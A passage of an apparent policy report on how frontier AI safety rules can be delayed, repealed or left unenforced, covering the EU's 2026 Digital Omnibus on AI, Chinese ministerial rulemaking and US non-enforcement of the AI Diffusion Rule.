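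The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, reports that the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes "technical in nature". The Council agreed its negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament adopted its own on 26 March.

Negotiators expected to finish in late April. They needed longer because they disagreed about the list of products that already fall under other safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal early on 7 May. National ambassadors approved it on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). The Council sent its written promise the same day, and the resolution in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation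 of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) cites it.

The Parliament passed the bill on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members were less satisfied with it than that margin suggests. According to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, the European Conservatives and Reformists, a right-wing group, had announced that they would abstain because the bill did not simplify the rules enough. The liberal Renew group and two groups further to the right also wanted more simplification. One of those two, Patriots for Europe, tried to have the whole deal rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135.

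The Council adopted the law on 29 June. The Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026) both give that date, although the Parliament's timeline gives 29 May. Ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs adopted it, since any group of ministers can formally approve a text that governments have already agreed. The presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

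The omnibus took 222 days from proposal to Council adoption, less than half the average for legislation agreed at first reading. The August deadline gave Parliament and the Council a reason to hurry, because without an agreement companies would have had to follow the high-risk rules without most of the standards. Supporters of the original dates were in the same weak position as supporters of Colorado's AI Act before it was due to start.

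### What the omnibus delayed, cut and added

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed dozens of provisions. These matter most:

| Subject | AI Act as passed in 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
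| Marking AI-generated content, for systems released before August 2026 | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | Due by 2 August 2026 | Due by 2 August 2027 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must try to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
| AI in machinery | High-risk requirements apply directly | The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028 |
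| Sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on systems made for this, or without reasonable safeguards against it, from 2 December 2026 |

The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient will normally be exempt from the high-risk rules. Companies that have outgrown the definition of a small business can use simplified paperwork and face lower maximum fines.

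The Parliament and the Council rejected some of the cuts the Commission had proposed. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff with a duty on governments and itself to promote such training. It had also wanted to end the registration of systems in sensitive fields that their providers judge not to be high-risk. The legislators kept a weaker training duty and restored the registration requirement, which White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* notes. They also set fixed start dates for the high-risk rules. The Commission had proposed starting those rules six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other support was ready, and no later than the dates in the table.

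The delay will exempt some systems for much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is on the market before that date, every later unit of the same type and model is covered too. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the requirements, unless it significantly redesigns the software or sells it for use by public authorities, in which case the deadline is August 2030. The Act already had a similar exemption, but the omnibus gave companies 16 more months to qualify for it.

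### A retreat or a cosmetic change?

The Greens and The Left told the Parliament that there was no need to reopen the AI Act and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", although they welcomed the ban on sexual deepfakes. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that the Commission had proposed far more than the targeted changes it described. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed weakening the training duty and ending registration.

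These critics can point to people who will apply for jobs or loans before December 2027 without the protections the Act had promised. They can also cite the Commission's estimate, reported by Niestadt, that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this, €222.75 million, would come from lifting the training duty on companies. Changes of that size are hard to describe as technical. The actual savings will probably be smaller, because the final law kept part of that duty.

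Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. She is right that most of what companies disliked is still in the Act. Developers of high-risk systems will still have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and provide for human oversight, so the omnibus changed little for a company that plans to launch such a system in 2029.

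For high-risk systems, "retreat" is still the better description. The exemption for systems already on the market makes the delay permanent for some products. The legislators could also delay the rules again if the standards are still missing in 2027, just as they postponed the deforestation regulation for a second time in December 2025.

### What happened to the duties on frontier models

The omnibus does not amend the Act's provisions on frontier safety duties and the models they cover (Articles 51 to 55) or on fines (Article 101). It also keeps the August 2027 compliance deadline for providers of models that were on the market before August 2025.

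The omnibus did change one provision on the voluntary code of practice that spells out these duties. The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The omnibus removed that power because, according to its preamble, such codes have limited legal effect and do not need formal approval. Developers can still use a code that the Commission has judged adequate to show that they comply, and the Commission can still write common rules if it finds the code inadequate. The change is therefore small, though the Commission loses one way of extending the code to companies that have not signed it.

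Other changes strengthen supervision of the same companies. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine its records and make its promises legally binding. If the company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. These powers cover finished systems, while the Act regulates the underlying models separately. The omnibus also requires adequate resources for the AI Office, but leaves the amount to the annual budget.

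The model duties were probably spared the delay because the official reasons for it fitted them poorly. National authorities were not ready, but the Commission enforces the model duties itself. Formal standards are also missing, including those for models, but model developers have had the code of practice to follow since July 2025. The duties had also applied for three months when the Commission made its proposal, and they would have remained in force if talks about them had failed, so their opponents could not use a deadline to win a concession.

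The survival of the model duties is only weak evidence that EU procedure protects them. The Commission did not propose repealing or postponing them, so the Parliament and the Council never had to decide whether to keep them.

### Stop the clock first, cut later

The EU can move much faster than it did with the omnibus. On 26 February 2025 the Commission proposed to delay two sustainability laws, one requiring companies to report on their social and environmental impact and the other requiring them to look for abuses in their supply chains. On 1 April the Parliament agreed to use its urgent procedure, which allows a vote without a committee report. It approved the delay on 3 April by 531 votes to 69, with 17 abstentions. The Council gave final approval on 14 April, 47 days after the proposal, and the amending law appeared in the Official Journal two days later.

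This "stop-the-clock" directive gave two more years to companies that had not yet begun reporting, and postponed the first supply-chain duties by one year, to July 2028. A directive is an EU law that member states must write into their own law, and they had until the end of 2025 to do so for this one. A regulation that delayed part of the AI Act would not need this step, so companies could benefit from it within days of publication.

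The Commission had split its plans into two bills, which it proposed on the same day. The second cut the duties themselves and took a year to pass. The European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, relied on groups to its right to pass the Parliament's position in November 2025, and the Council adopted the final law in February 2026. That law exempted most of the companies that the reporting rules would have covered. Because of the first bill, many of these companies never had to publish a report.

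A future Commission could do the same with the frontier safety duties, first suspending the duties or the fines and then negotiating deeper cuts while the suspension was in force. If it moved as fast as the stop-the-clock directive, a suspension proposed on 1 February 2027 would have the Council's final approval by 20 March. Four countries with a large enough combined population could still block it, as could a majority in the Parliament. A suspension would also be harder to justify than the earlier delays, because developers already have to comply with these duties and could not plausibly claim to need more time to prepare.

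The next opportunity for amendment may come soon. The Commission described its digital package of November 2025 as a first step and is also reviewing the combined effect of all EU digital laws. It closed a public consultation for that review in March 2026. If the review led to a proposal to weaken the model duties, the proposal would go to the Parliament elected in 2024, unless the Commission waited until after the 2029 election.

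## How do Chinese ministries revise or withdraw their own rules?

A Chinese ministry can revise or withdraw its own rule without a vote in any legislature. It follows the same steps it used to write the rule, which usually take a few months. The State Council can also change or annul the rule without the ministry's consent, and the Communist Party leadership can direct both the ministry and the State Council.

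### The legal ladder

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the kinds of legislation below the constitution and determines who can change each. It does not cover documents that rank below departmental rules.

| Level | Who makes and changes it | How they decide | Who else can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | A majority of all members | The full Congress can change or annul its Standing Committee's laws |
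| State Council regulation | The State Council | Usually a meeting of its leaders, then the premier's signature | The Standing Committee can annul it if it conflicts with the constitution or a law |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or agency, or several together | A ministry meeting, then the minister's signature | The State Council can change or annul it |
| Normative document | Any government body, within its powers | The body's own approval | Higher government bodies |

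Article 108 gives the State Council more power over ministries than the legislature has over the State Council. The State Council can rewrite a departmental rule because it finds the rule "inappropriate", but the legislature's Standing Committee can annul a State Council regulation only if the regulation conflicts with higher law.

Laws take the longest to change. NPC Observer, a website on China's legislature, reports that a bill normally goes through three readings over six to fourteen months. A narrow amendment with broad support can pass after one reading.

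Normative documents are the easiest to change. Shaanxi's *陕西省行政规范性文件制定和监督管理办法* (陕西省人民政府, 2018) defines them as published documents, other than rules, that bind the public generally and apply repeatedly. For example, *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (高, 2026) reports that the National Data Administration published draft "opinions" on data for AI on 26 November. Its twelve measures cover subjects such as the use of data in training and liability when data changes hands.

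A document's title doesn't reliably indicate its rank. Ministries may call their rules "provisions" or "measures" but not "regulations", and they also use "measures" for normative documents. For example, China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, were attached to a notice instead of a numbered ministerial order, as normative documents normally are.

### Seven steps to a rule, or to its repeal

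The State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* (2017) set out how ministries make rules. A rule that breaks these procedures is void. The full Chinese text from the 国务院 (2017), as the State Council calls itself in Chinese, contains these steps:

1. Project approval (Articles 10 to 13). A unit inside the ministry explains why it needs a rule. The ministry's leaders approve an annual plan, which they can adjust during the year.
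2. Drafting and comment (Articles 14 to 18). The drafters consult other ministries whose work the rule affects and publish the draft with an explanation. The public generally has at least 30 days to comment. If the rule would greatly affect people's rights and opinion is divided, the drafters may have to hold a hearing and announce it 30 days ahead.
3. Legal review (Articles 19 to 26). The ministry's legal office checks the draft against higher law and Party policy. It can send the draft back if other departments strongly disagree and the drafters have not properly consulted them.
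4. Decision (Article 27). A meeting of the ministry's leaders decides whether to adopt the rule.
5. Signature and publication (Articles 29 to 31). The minister signs an order, and the ministry publishes the rule promptly.
6. Entry into force (Article 32). The rule takes effect at least 30 days after publication. It can take effect at once if it concerns national security, exchange rates or monetary policy, or if waiting would hinder its implementation.
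7. Filing (Article 34). Within 30 days of publication, the legal office files the rule with the State Council.

Article 39 applies the same procedure to amendment and repeal. Suppose an agency published a draft repeal of one of its AI rules on 1 February 2027. Comments would close on 3 March. If the agency's leaders approved the repeal a week later and the agency published it on 12 March, the rule would end on 11 April, 69 days after the draft appeared. If the agency invoked the exception for immediate effect, it would end after 39 days. By comparison, the EU's stop-the-clock directive took 47 days.

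The comment period became a general requirement only in May 2018, under amendments described in The Regulatory Review's *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (2018). The requirement has two weaknesses. Ministries need not publish drafts that the law requires them to keep secret, and they can set a shorter period because the minimum length applies only "generally". A ministry must consider comments, but nobody outside the government can make it follow them.

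A ministry may be able to change a rule's effect without amending it. Article 33 lets it issue an official interpretation when a provision needs clarifying or new circumstances arise, and the interpretation has the same force as the rule. The ministry's legal office drafts the interpretation and the ministry approves it, with no compulsory period for public comment. For example, a ministry could decide that a duty on "providers" does not cover a new kind of AI product.

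Chinese ministries routinely repeal their own rules formally. The State Council's gazette lists decrees in which the Ministry of Natural Resources annulled its "fifth batch" of rules and the State Council's human resources ministry annulled several of its own. Article 37 requires ministries to review their rules periodically and to amend or repeal those that no longer suit "comprehensively deepening reform" or the needs of the economy. A ministry can therefore lawfully repeal a rule because the leadership's economic priorities have changed.

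Chinese courts can do little to stop a ministry from repealing a rule. They can decline to apply a departmental rule that conflicts with a law, but nobody can sue to have a rule struck down or restored. US courts can make an agency justify a repeal.

### Higher law, other ministries and the Ministry of Justice

A departmental rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry cannot add to companies' obligations without such a basis, nor can it reduce its own statutory duties. A ministry therefore needs this legal basis to create a frontier safety duty, but it can usually remove one without it unless a law or State Council regulation requires the duty.

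The Cybersecurity Law gives ministries some basis for requiring AI safety tests. Since January 2026 it has included an article on AI that calls for better risk monitoring and stronger safety supervision. But the article sets no minimum that developers must meet, so a ministry that used it to require tests could later withdraw the requirement.

Joint rules are harder to change. When a subject falls within the powers of several departments, they must issue a rule together, and the heads of all the departments sign it. A rule that one of them issues alone is void. Seven agencies issued the 2023 generative AI measures, so repealing them should require the heads of all seven to sign. In practice, an instruction from the State Council or the Party leadership could secure those signatures quickly.

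The State Council also checks rules after publication. This procedure, called recording and review, dates from 2001. The State Council's *法规规章备案审查条例* (2024) updated it with effect from 1 November 2024. NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* (2024) explains that the Ministry of Justice reviews newly filed rules on the State Council's behalf, normally within two months. It can first ask the issuing ministry informally to correct a rule, then send a written opinion, and finally take the matter to the State Council. Citizens and companies can also ask for a review if they think a rule conflicts with a law or a State Council regulation.

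In 2023 the Ministry of Justice reported finding 75 pieces of problematic legislation, including 23 administrative rules that the issuing bodies then corrected. That figure includes rules made by local governments as well as ministries, so it does not measure how often national ministries have had to correct their rules. The new regulation requires the Ministry of Justice to report its work to the State Council every year, but does not require it to report to the public.

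Reviewers now also check whether a rule conforms to the Party leadership's "major decisions and plans" and fits the "actual situation". These tests could lead to the removal of a badly designed or outdated rule, but they would do little to preserve a duty the leadership no longer wanted, because reviewers would be comparing the rule with the leadership's latest policy.

### A regulator with two names

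The Cyberspace Administration of China, which wrote or co-wrote most of the country's AI rules, is both a state agency and an office of the Communist Party. In Party documents it is called the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. Its website uses both names.

The agency chooses between its state name and its Party name according to the task. Han Kun's *新法规目录* (2026), a law firm's list of new Chinese legislation, records two draft rules that the agency published under its state name on 3 April 2026, one of them on digital humans. The next day the agency issued a notice on tipping in live broadcasts under its Party name. The state procedure for making rules does not apply to Party documents, so the agency can issue instructions under its Party name without a comment period or a filing with the Ministry of Justice.

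The double role also lets the rules change faster when Party priorities change. The officials who draft an AI rule work for both the Party commission and the government, and do not have to wait for a new cabinet or a vote. The Party's support can also protect a rule. If Xi wanted a frontier safety duty, the agency would be unlikely to repeal it, however easy the formal procedure.

Other Chinese regulators answer to the Party more openly. The cryptography regulator, 国家密码管理局 (2021), published draft procedures for comment that would require it to get a central leading group's approval before issuing an important rule. Under the State Council's general procedures, ministries must report major economic and social rules to the Party committee at their own level. The Party is an additional veto player in these cases, although the public seldom learns when it has vetoed a rule.

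### Generative AI: strict in April, milder in July

The Cyberspace Administration published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It took comments until 10 May, and seven agencies issued the final measures on 10 July. DigiChina, a Stanford project, describes the changes between the draft and final measures as significant (*Forum*, 2023).

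| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final measures of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who develops or uses generative AI products to serve the public in China | Providers of services to the public in China; research and internal company use are exempt |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every public service, before launch | Only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
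| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no deadline for retraining |
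| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of their own |

The change in the accuracy rule mattered most. The draft required everything a language model produced to be true, which no developer could guarantee, so every company would have been in breach from the first day. The final measures require an effort that companies can make. They also include new language about encouraging innovation. The agencies that signed them included those responsible for industry, science and economic planning, which had more reason than a content regulator to want a Chinese AI industry.

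As New York did with the RAISE Act, the agencies softened the measures before any duty had taken effect. The revision took 90 days. It kept the controls on political content, which the Party cared about most, and mostly removed demands that were costly or impossible to meet.

### Data exports: a new rule overrides an old one

China relaxed its data-export rules after companies had begun to comply. From September 2022, the Cyberspace Administration required a government security assessment for many transfers of personal data abroad. From June 2023, companies that exported less data could instead sign a standard contract with the foreign recipient and file it with the authorities. Foreign businesses complained that even ordinary transfers, such as sending staff records to a head office, had become slow and uncertain.

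In August 2023 the State Council, trying to attract foreign investment, told officials to look for easier ways to handle data exports. The Cyberspace Administration published draft provisions to relax the rules on 28 September and allowed 17 days for comments, including a week-long national holiday. It issued the final provisions on 22 March 2024, and they took effect the same day.

Under the 2022 rules, a company that sent the ordinary contact details of 300,000 customers abroad in a year needed a security assessment, because it had passed the threshold of 100,000 people. Since March 2024 it has needed only a standard contract or a certification, and a company that exports the details of 50,000 customers needs neither. The new provisions also exempt transfers needed for purposes such as booking a hotel abroad or managing staff under lawful employment rules.

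The agency left its earlier measures in place but provided that the new provisions would prevail wherever the two conflicted. This was lawful because China's Personal Information Protection Law, passed in 2021, let the agency set the volume of data that triggers an assessment and create exceptions. The law required the assessment, but the agency could still decide how many companies had to undergo it. The FRONTIER Act would give a US official similar power over the act's thresholds.

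After the relaxation, companies still needed an assessment to export "important data", a category tied to national security, or the sensitive personal data of 10,000 people or more. The leadership wanted to attract more foreign investment without compromising its main security concern.

### Online games: a draft disappears

On 22 December 2023, the National Press and Publication Administration, which licenses video games, published draft measures that would have limited spending in online games. The measures would have banned companies from rewarding players for logging in every day or for adding money to their accounts for the first time. Tencent's shares fell by about 12% in Hong Kong that day and NetEase's by about 25%.

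The regulator began to back down almost immediately. On Saturday it said it would study the industry's concerns and improve the draft, and on Monday it approved 105 new games. In early January, Reuters reported that the authorities had removed Feng Shixin, a senior publishing official in the Party's propaganda department, which oversees the regulator. The comment period ended on 22 January 2024, and by the next day the draft was gone from the regulator's website, without announcement or explanation.

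The procedure allowed this, because a ministry doesn't have to adopt a draft or explain why it has dropped one. The draft had never been binding, so withdrawing it removed no existing duty. But the episode also showed other regulators that publishing a strict rule when the economy is weak could end an official's career. An agency considering costly safety tests for AI would have reason to consider that risk, especially now that several Chinese AI developers have listed their shares.

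### New AI rules since 2025

The 2023 generative AI measures are still labelled "interim", but the authorities have kept them in use. The Cyberspace Administration (国家网信办) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had filed under them by 31 October 2026, including 133 in the previous two months. Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had gone through a simpler registration.

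Regulators have mostly added rules for new uses of AI instead of rewriting the old ones. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces the rules from recommendation algorithms in March 2022, through synthetic media in January 2023, to human-like AI in 2026. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) describes the labelling rules of September 2025 as a further addition. They require visible or embedded marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The law firm Latham & Watkins also lists joint measures on the ethical review of AI, issued on 20 March 2026.

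The measures on human-like AI, which cover products such as AI companions, went through a revision like the one in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration alone published the draft on 27 December 2025 (国家网信办, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). According to the tracker Digital Policy Alert, comments closed on 25 January 2026, and the agency and four others adopted the final measures on 10 April. The measures took effect on 15 July.

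The draft of China's interim measures on humanlike interactive AI services covered any product or service that imitated a human personality and interacted emotionally with users. The final text covers only services that offer "continuous" emotional interaction, according to a Japanese translation, シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The draft might have covered a shopping assistant that occasionally sympathises with an unhappy customer, but the final version probably doesn't.

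The final measures still placed new duties on companies. Latham & Watkins reports that a provider must assess safety and send the results to the provincial authorities before launching a service, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These checks resemble frontier safety duties in form, but they depend on the number of users rather than the model's capabilities, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally without reaching either threshold.

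### A faster route for the State Council

The State Council made it easier to change legislation one level above departmental rules in 2026. Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026) reports that Premier Li Qiang signed a revised procedure for State Council regulations, which took effect on 1 July. It calls for faster work on a regulation that meets four conditions:

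- the work of the Party and the state urgently requires it;
- the public is eager for it;
- it has a narrow scope;
- the parties concerned have no major dispute about it.

The usual process also has four stages, according to NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025): a proposal enters the State Council's annual plan, a ministry drafts it, the Ministry of Justice reviews it, and the State Council's leaders approve it before the premier signs. The public normally has 30 days to comment, unless the State Council decides not to consult. Zhang's official account of the revision (*People's Daily*, 2026) mentions no fixed deadline for the faster work. Officials can probably save time by prioritizing a proposal and shortening the exchanges between ministries.

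A broad regulation on frontier AI would be unlikely to meet the conditions, because ministries responsible for security and for industry would want different things. A one-clause amendment to postpone a duty could meet them more easily. The revision therefore speeds up small changes in either direction. The State Council can also temporarily suspend part of one of its regulations in a limited area. The revised procedure requires officials to assess such a suspension promptly and then either amend the provision or restore it.

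The State Council repeals its own regulations too. In 环球网's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, a deputy justice minister describes a review of all 600 or so regulations in force. Over five years, the authorities revised 58 laws and regulations in seven batches and abolished 28.

Chinese authorities are also updating the regulations on which ministries base their rules. A draft revision of 3 July 2026 would make internet companies continually verify users' account information (Mok, 2026, *Cyberspace Administration of China, Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services*). It would revise a State Council regulation from 2000 that the Cyberspace Administration cited as one of the legal bases for its draft on human-like AI. If the State Council changed such a regulation, the new version would override any departmental rule that conflicted with it.

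Comprehensive AI legislation has moved much more slowly. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work on an AI law, yet in 2026 the justice ministry was still promising to speed up research on one. The state planning agency also promised in July to accelerate the law, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A frontier safety duty in such a law would be harder for a ministry to change than one in a departmental rule, because changing it would take a vote of the Standing Committee. The law would add little protection against the Party leadership, which controls what the Standing Committee votes on.

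### Swings or steady build-up?

Scholars disagree about whether Chinese regulation is volatile. Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *High Wire* (2024) that it swings between lax enforcement and crackdowns. In her account, regulators go easy on a favoured industry while the top leaders want growth, and bad news is slow to reach those leaders. Once the leaders change their minds, agencies compete to show their loyalty and go too far. The economic damage then forces the leaders to ease off. Her main evidence is the campaign against internet companies that began in late 2020, but the draft gaming rules also fit her account well. An agency went further than the leadership wanted, investors panicked, and the draft disappeared within a month or so.

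Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes a steadier process in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), in which regulators write a rule for one application of AI, learn from it and reuse its tools in the next. For example, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms introduced a register of algorithms, and the 2023 measures on generative AI used it again. Sheehan expected these separate rules to prepare the way for a broader AI law.

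The two accounts overlap only partly, because Angela Huyue Zhang mostly studies how harshly officials treat companies, while Sheehan studies what the rules contain and how officials develop them. Officials can enforce the same rule strictly one year and gently the next. Sheehan also sees some movement back and forth. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), he and Scott Singer argue that Beijing tends to tighten AI policy when it feels confident about the economy and its technology, and to loosen it when it feels weak or behind.

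For the written rules on AI, the record so far supports Sheehan's view. The main measures of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force through a property slump, a campaign to win back private investors and growing competition with the United States. Regulators softened AI rules mainly at the draft stage. The best evidence against his view is the loosening of data-export rules, because it removed duties that companies were already meeting at a time when the leadership was worried about growth.

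China's AI rules have been durable, but frontier safety duties may not be. Most of the existing rules serve the Party's lasting interest in controlling information, so the leadership has had little reason to remove them. A duty to delay a powerful model for safety tests would impose a burden more like that of the data-export rules, because it could slow Chinese companies in a race that the leadership wants them to win. If the leadership came to see such a duty as an obstacle, the ministry that issued it could remove it within about ten weeks.

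## How can a rule lose its force without being repealed?

A rule can stop affecting what companies do without being repealed. Officials can announce that they will not enforce it, or change the mission, staff or budget of the body that carries it out. They can alter the thresholds and guidance that determine how it applies. They can also leave their powers unused, which is the hardest of the four to challenge because there may be no decision to object to.

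### Commerce stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule

In the last week of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control on advanced AI chips. It also bound frontier developers directly by requiring licences for many exports of the most advanced models' weights. Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May Commerce announced in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and would repeal and replace it later.

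Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement. GAO issued its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), on 12 May 2026, a year after the press release. It found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that a promise not to enforce it against anyone was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, Commerce should therefore have sent the promise to both chambers of Congress before acting on it.

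The decision changed little. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, pointed out that GAO cannot force the department to enforce its rules. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026), but Congress could hardly have cancelled the non-enforcement policy without Trump's signature.

Commerce eventually repealed most of the rule. It sent a final text to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew the text two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026, 555 days after the press release, through a new export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In the new rule, Commerce confirmed that it had never enforced the old one. The repeal removed the control on model weights, but a few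 other provisions survived, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The department could have suspended the rule properly in May 2025, because export law lets it change its rules without taking public comments first. In November 2025 it did publish a one-year suspension of a different rule, which extended export restrictions to companies affiliated with blacklisted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged that suspension to 10 January 2027. Companies know when it ends and can rely on it until then.

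The press release did not give them that certainty. The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to pursue export violations. A company that exported chips on 1 June 2025 without a licence the rule required could in theory have faced a penalty until June 2030, though it could have argued that it relied on the government's promise.

Non-enforcement is also easier to undo than a repeal. Until 19 November 2026, a new commerce secretary could have started enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule with another announcement. Restoring the control on model weights now requires a new rule.

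American courts rarely intervene when an agency does nothing. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. It left open an exception for an agency that abandons its legal responsibilities altogether. In 2023 it ruled that Texas and Louisiana had no right to sue the federal government for arresting too few immigrants. Someone who wanted a frontier safety duty enforced would probably find it even harder to show the personal injury needed to sue.

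### The AI Safety Institute gets a new mission

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. It could not compel developers to do anything, and no statute required it to exist. Its first director left in February 2025. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation.

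Under its new mission, the center kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new tasks included assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Because it continued to examine some of the gravest dangers, the center is a weak example of a safety body losing its force. It does clearly show how easily a department can redirect such a body, since Lutnick needed no vote, public comment or court's permission to change its mission.

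The same method could weaken a binding duty. The Great American AI Act draft would require developers to report incidents to this center. If a commerce secretary moved the center's staff elsewhere, developers would still have to file reports, but there might be no one to read them.

A statute gives some protection against this. In February 2025 the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, told its staff to stop almost all work. Employees' unions and other groups sued, and the next month a federal judge ordered the bureau to keep doing what its statute required. The government appealed. The AI Safety Institute's staff could not have made the same argument, because Congress had given the institute no tasks.

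### How the EU can change a duty without amending the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest model duties depend on a threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Commission can adjust through delegated acts under Article 51 when advances in technology make this necessary. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.

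Suppose the Commission adopted an act on 1 March 2027 that raised the threshold to 10^26, and sent it to both institutions that day. The act would take effect if neither objected by 1 June, or by 1 September if the deadline was extended. Developers of models between the old and new thresholds would no longer automatically have to test for systemic risks or report serious incidents. The Commission could still designate such a model individually if it was as capable as the larger ones.

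Supporters of a duty would find it much harder to block a delegated act changing the threshold than an amendment to the AI Act. Germany, France, Malta and Denmark together have enough people to block an amendment in the Council, but stopping a delegated act there takes a qualified majority against it. Because the Council is not voting on a Commission proposal, that means at least 20 states, instead of the usual 15, with 65% of the EU's population. The Parliament needs 361 votes to stop a delegated act, so abstentions and absences in effect help the Commission.

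A delegated act may not change the essential elements of the law, and a member state, the Parliament or the Council can ask the Court of Justice to annul one that does. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time. That power expires in August 2029 but renews automatically for another five years unless either of them objects. The Commission may have good reason to raise the threshold, because rising computing power will bring more ordinary models above it. It could also lower the threshold if smaller models became dangerous.

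The voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, can change with even less formality, because the AI Office can organise a revision without a vote in Parliament or the Council. The December 2024 draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The March 2025 draft made this assessment optional, and it stayed optional in the final version that July.

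The deadlines for reporting serious incidents are also in the code. The Act requires reports "without undue delay", while the code sets limits from two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. If a revised code set longer limits, companies that follow it could report later without any change to the Act. A company can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it complies with the Act.

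The Commission's guidelines affect who has to comply. In April 2025 the Commission suggested that a model trained with more than 10^22 operations should normally count as general-purpose. The final guidelines in July raised the figure tenfold, to 10^23, which freed smaller models but not frontier ones. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's frontier model normally takes on the duties itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. The Commission can revise that fraction on its own. The guidelines do not bind courts, but companies plan around them because the Commission is also the enforcer.

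Formal technical standards would make the duties more stable, because changing the standards involves outside standards bodies. But the European Parliament reported that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Until standards exist, much of what the EU's frontier safety duties require in practice will depend on documents that the Commission can help rewrite.

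### Four months of EU enforcement

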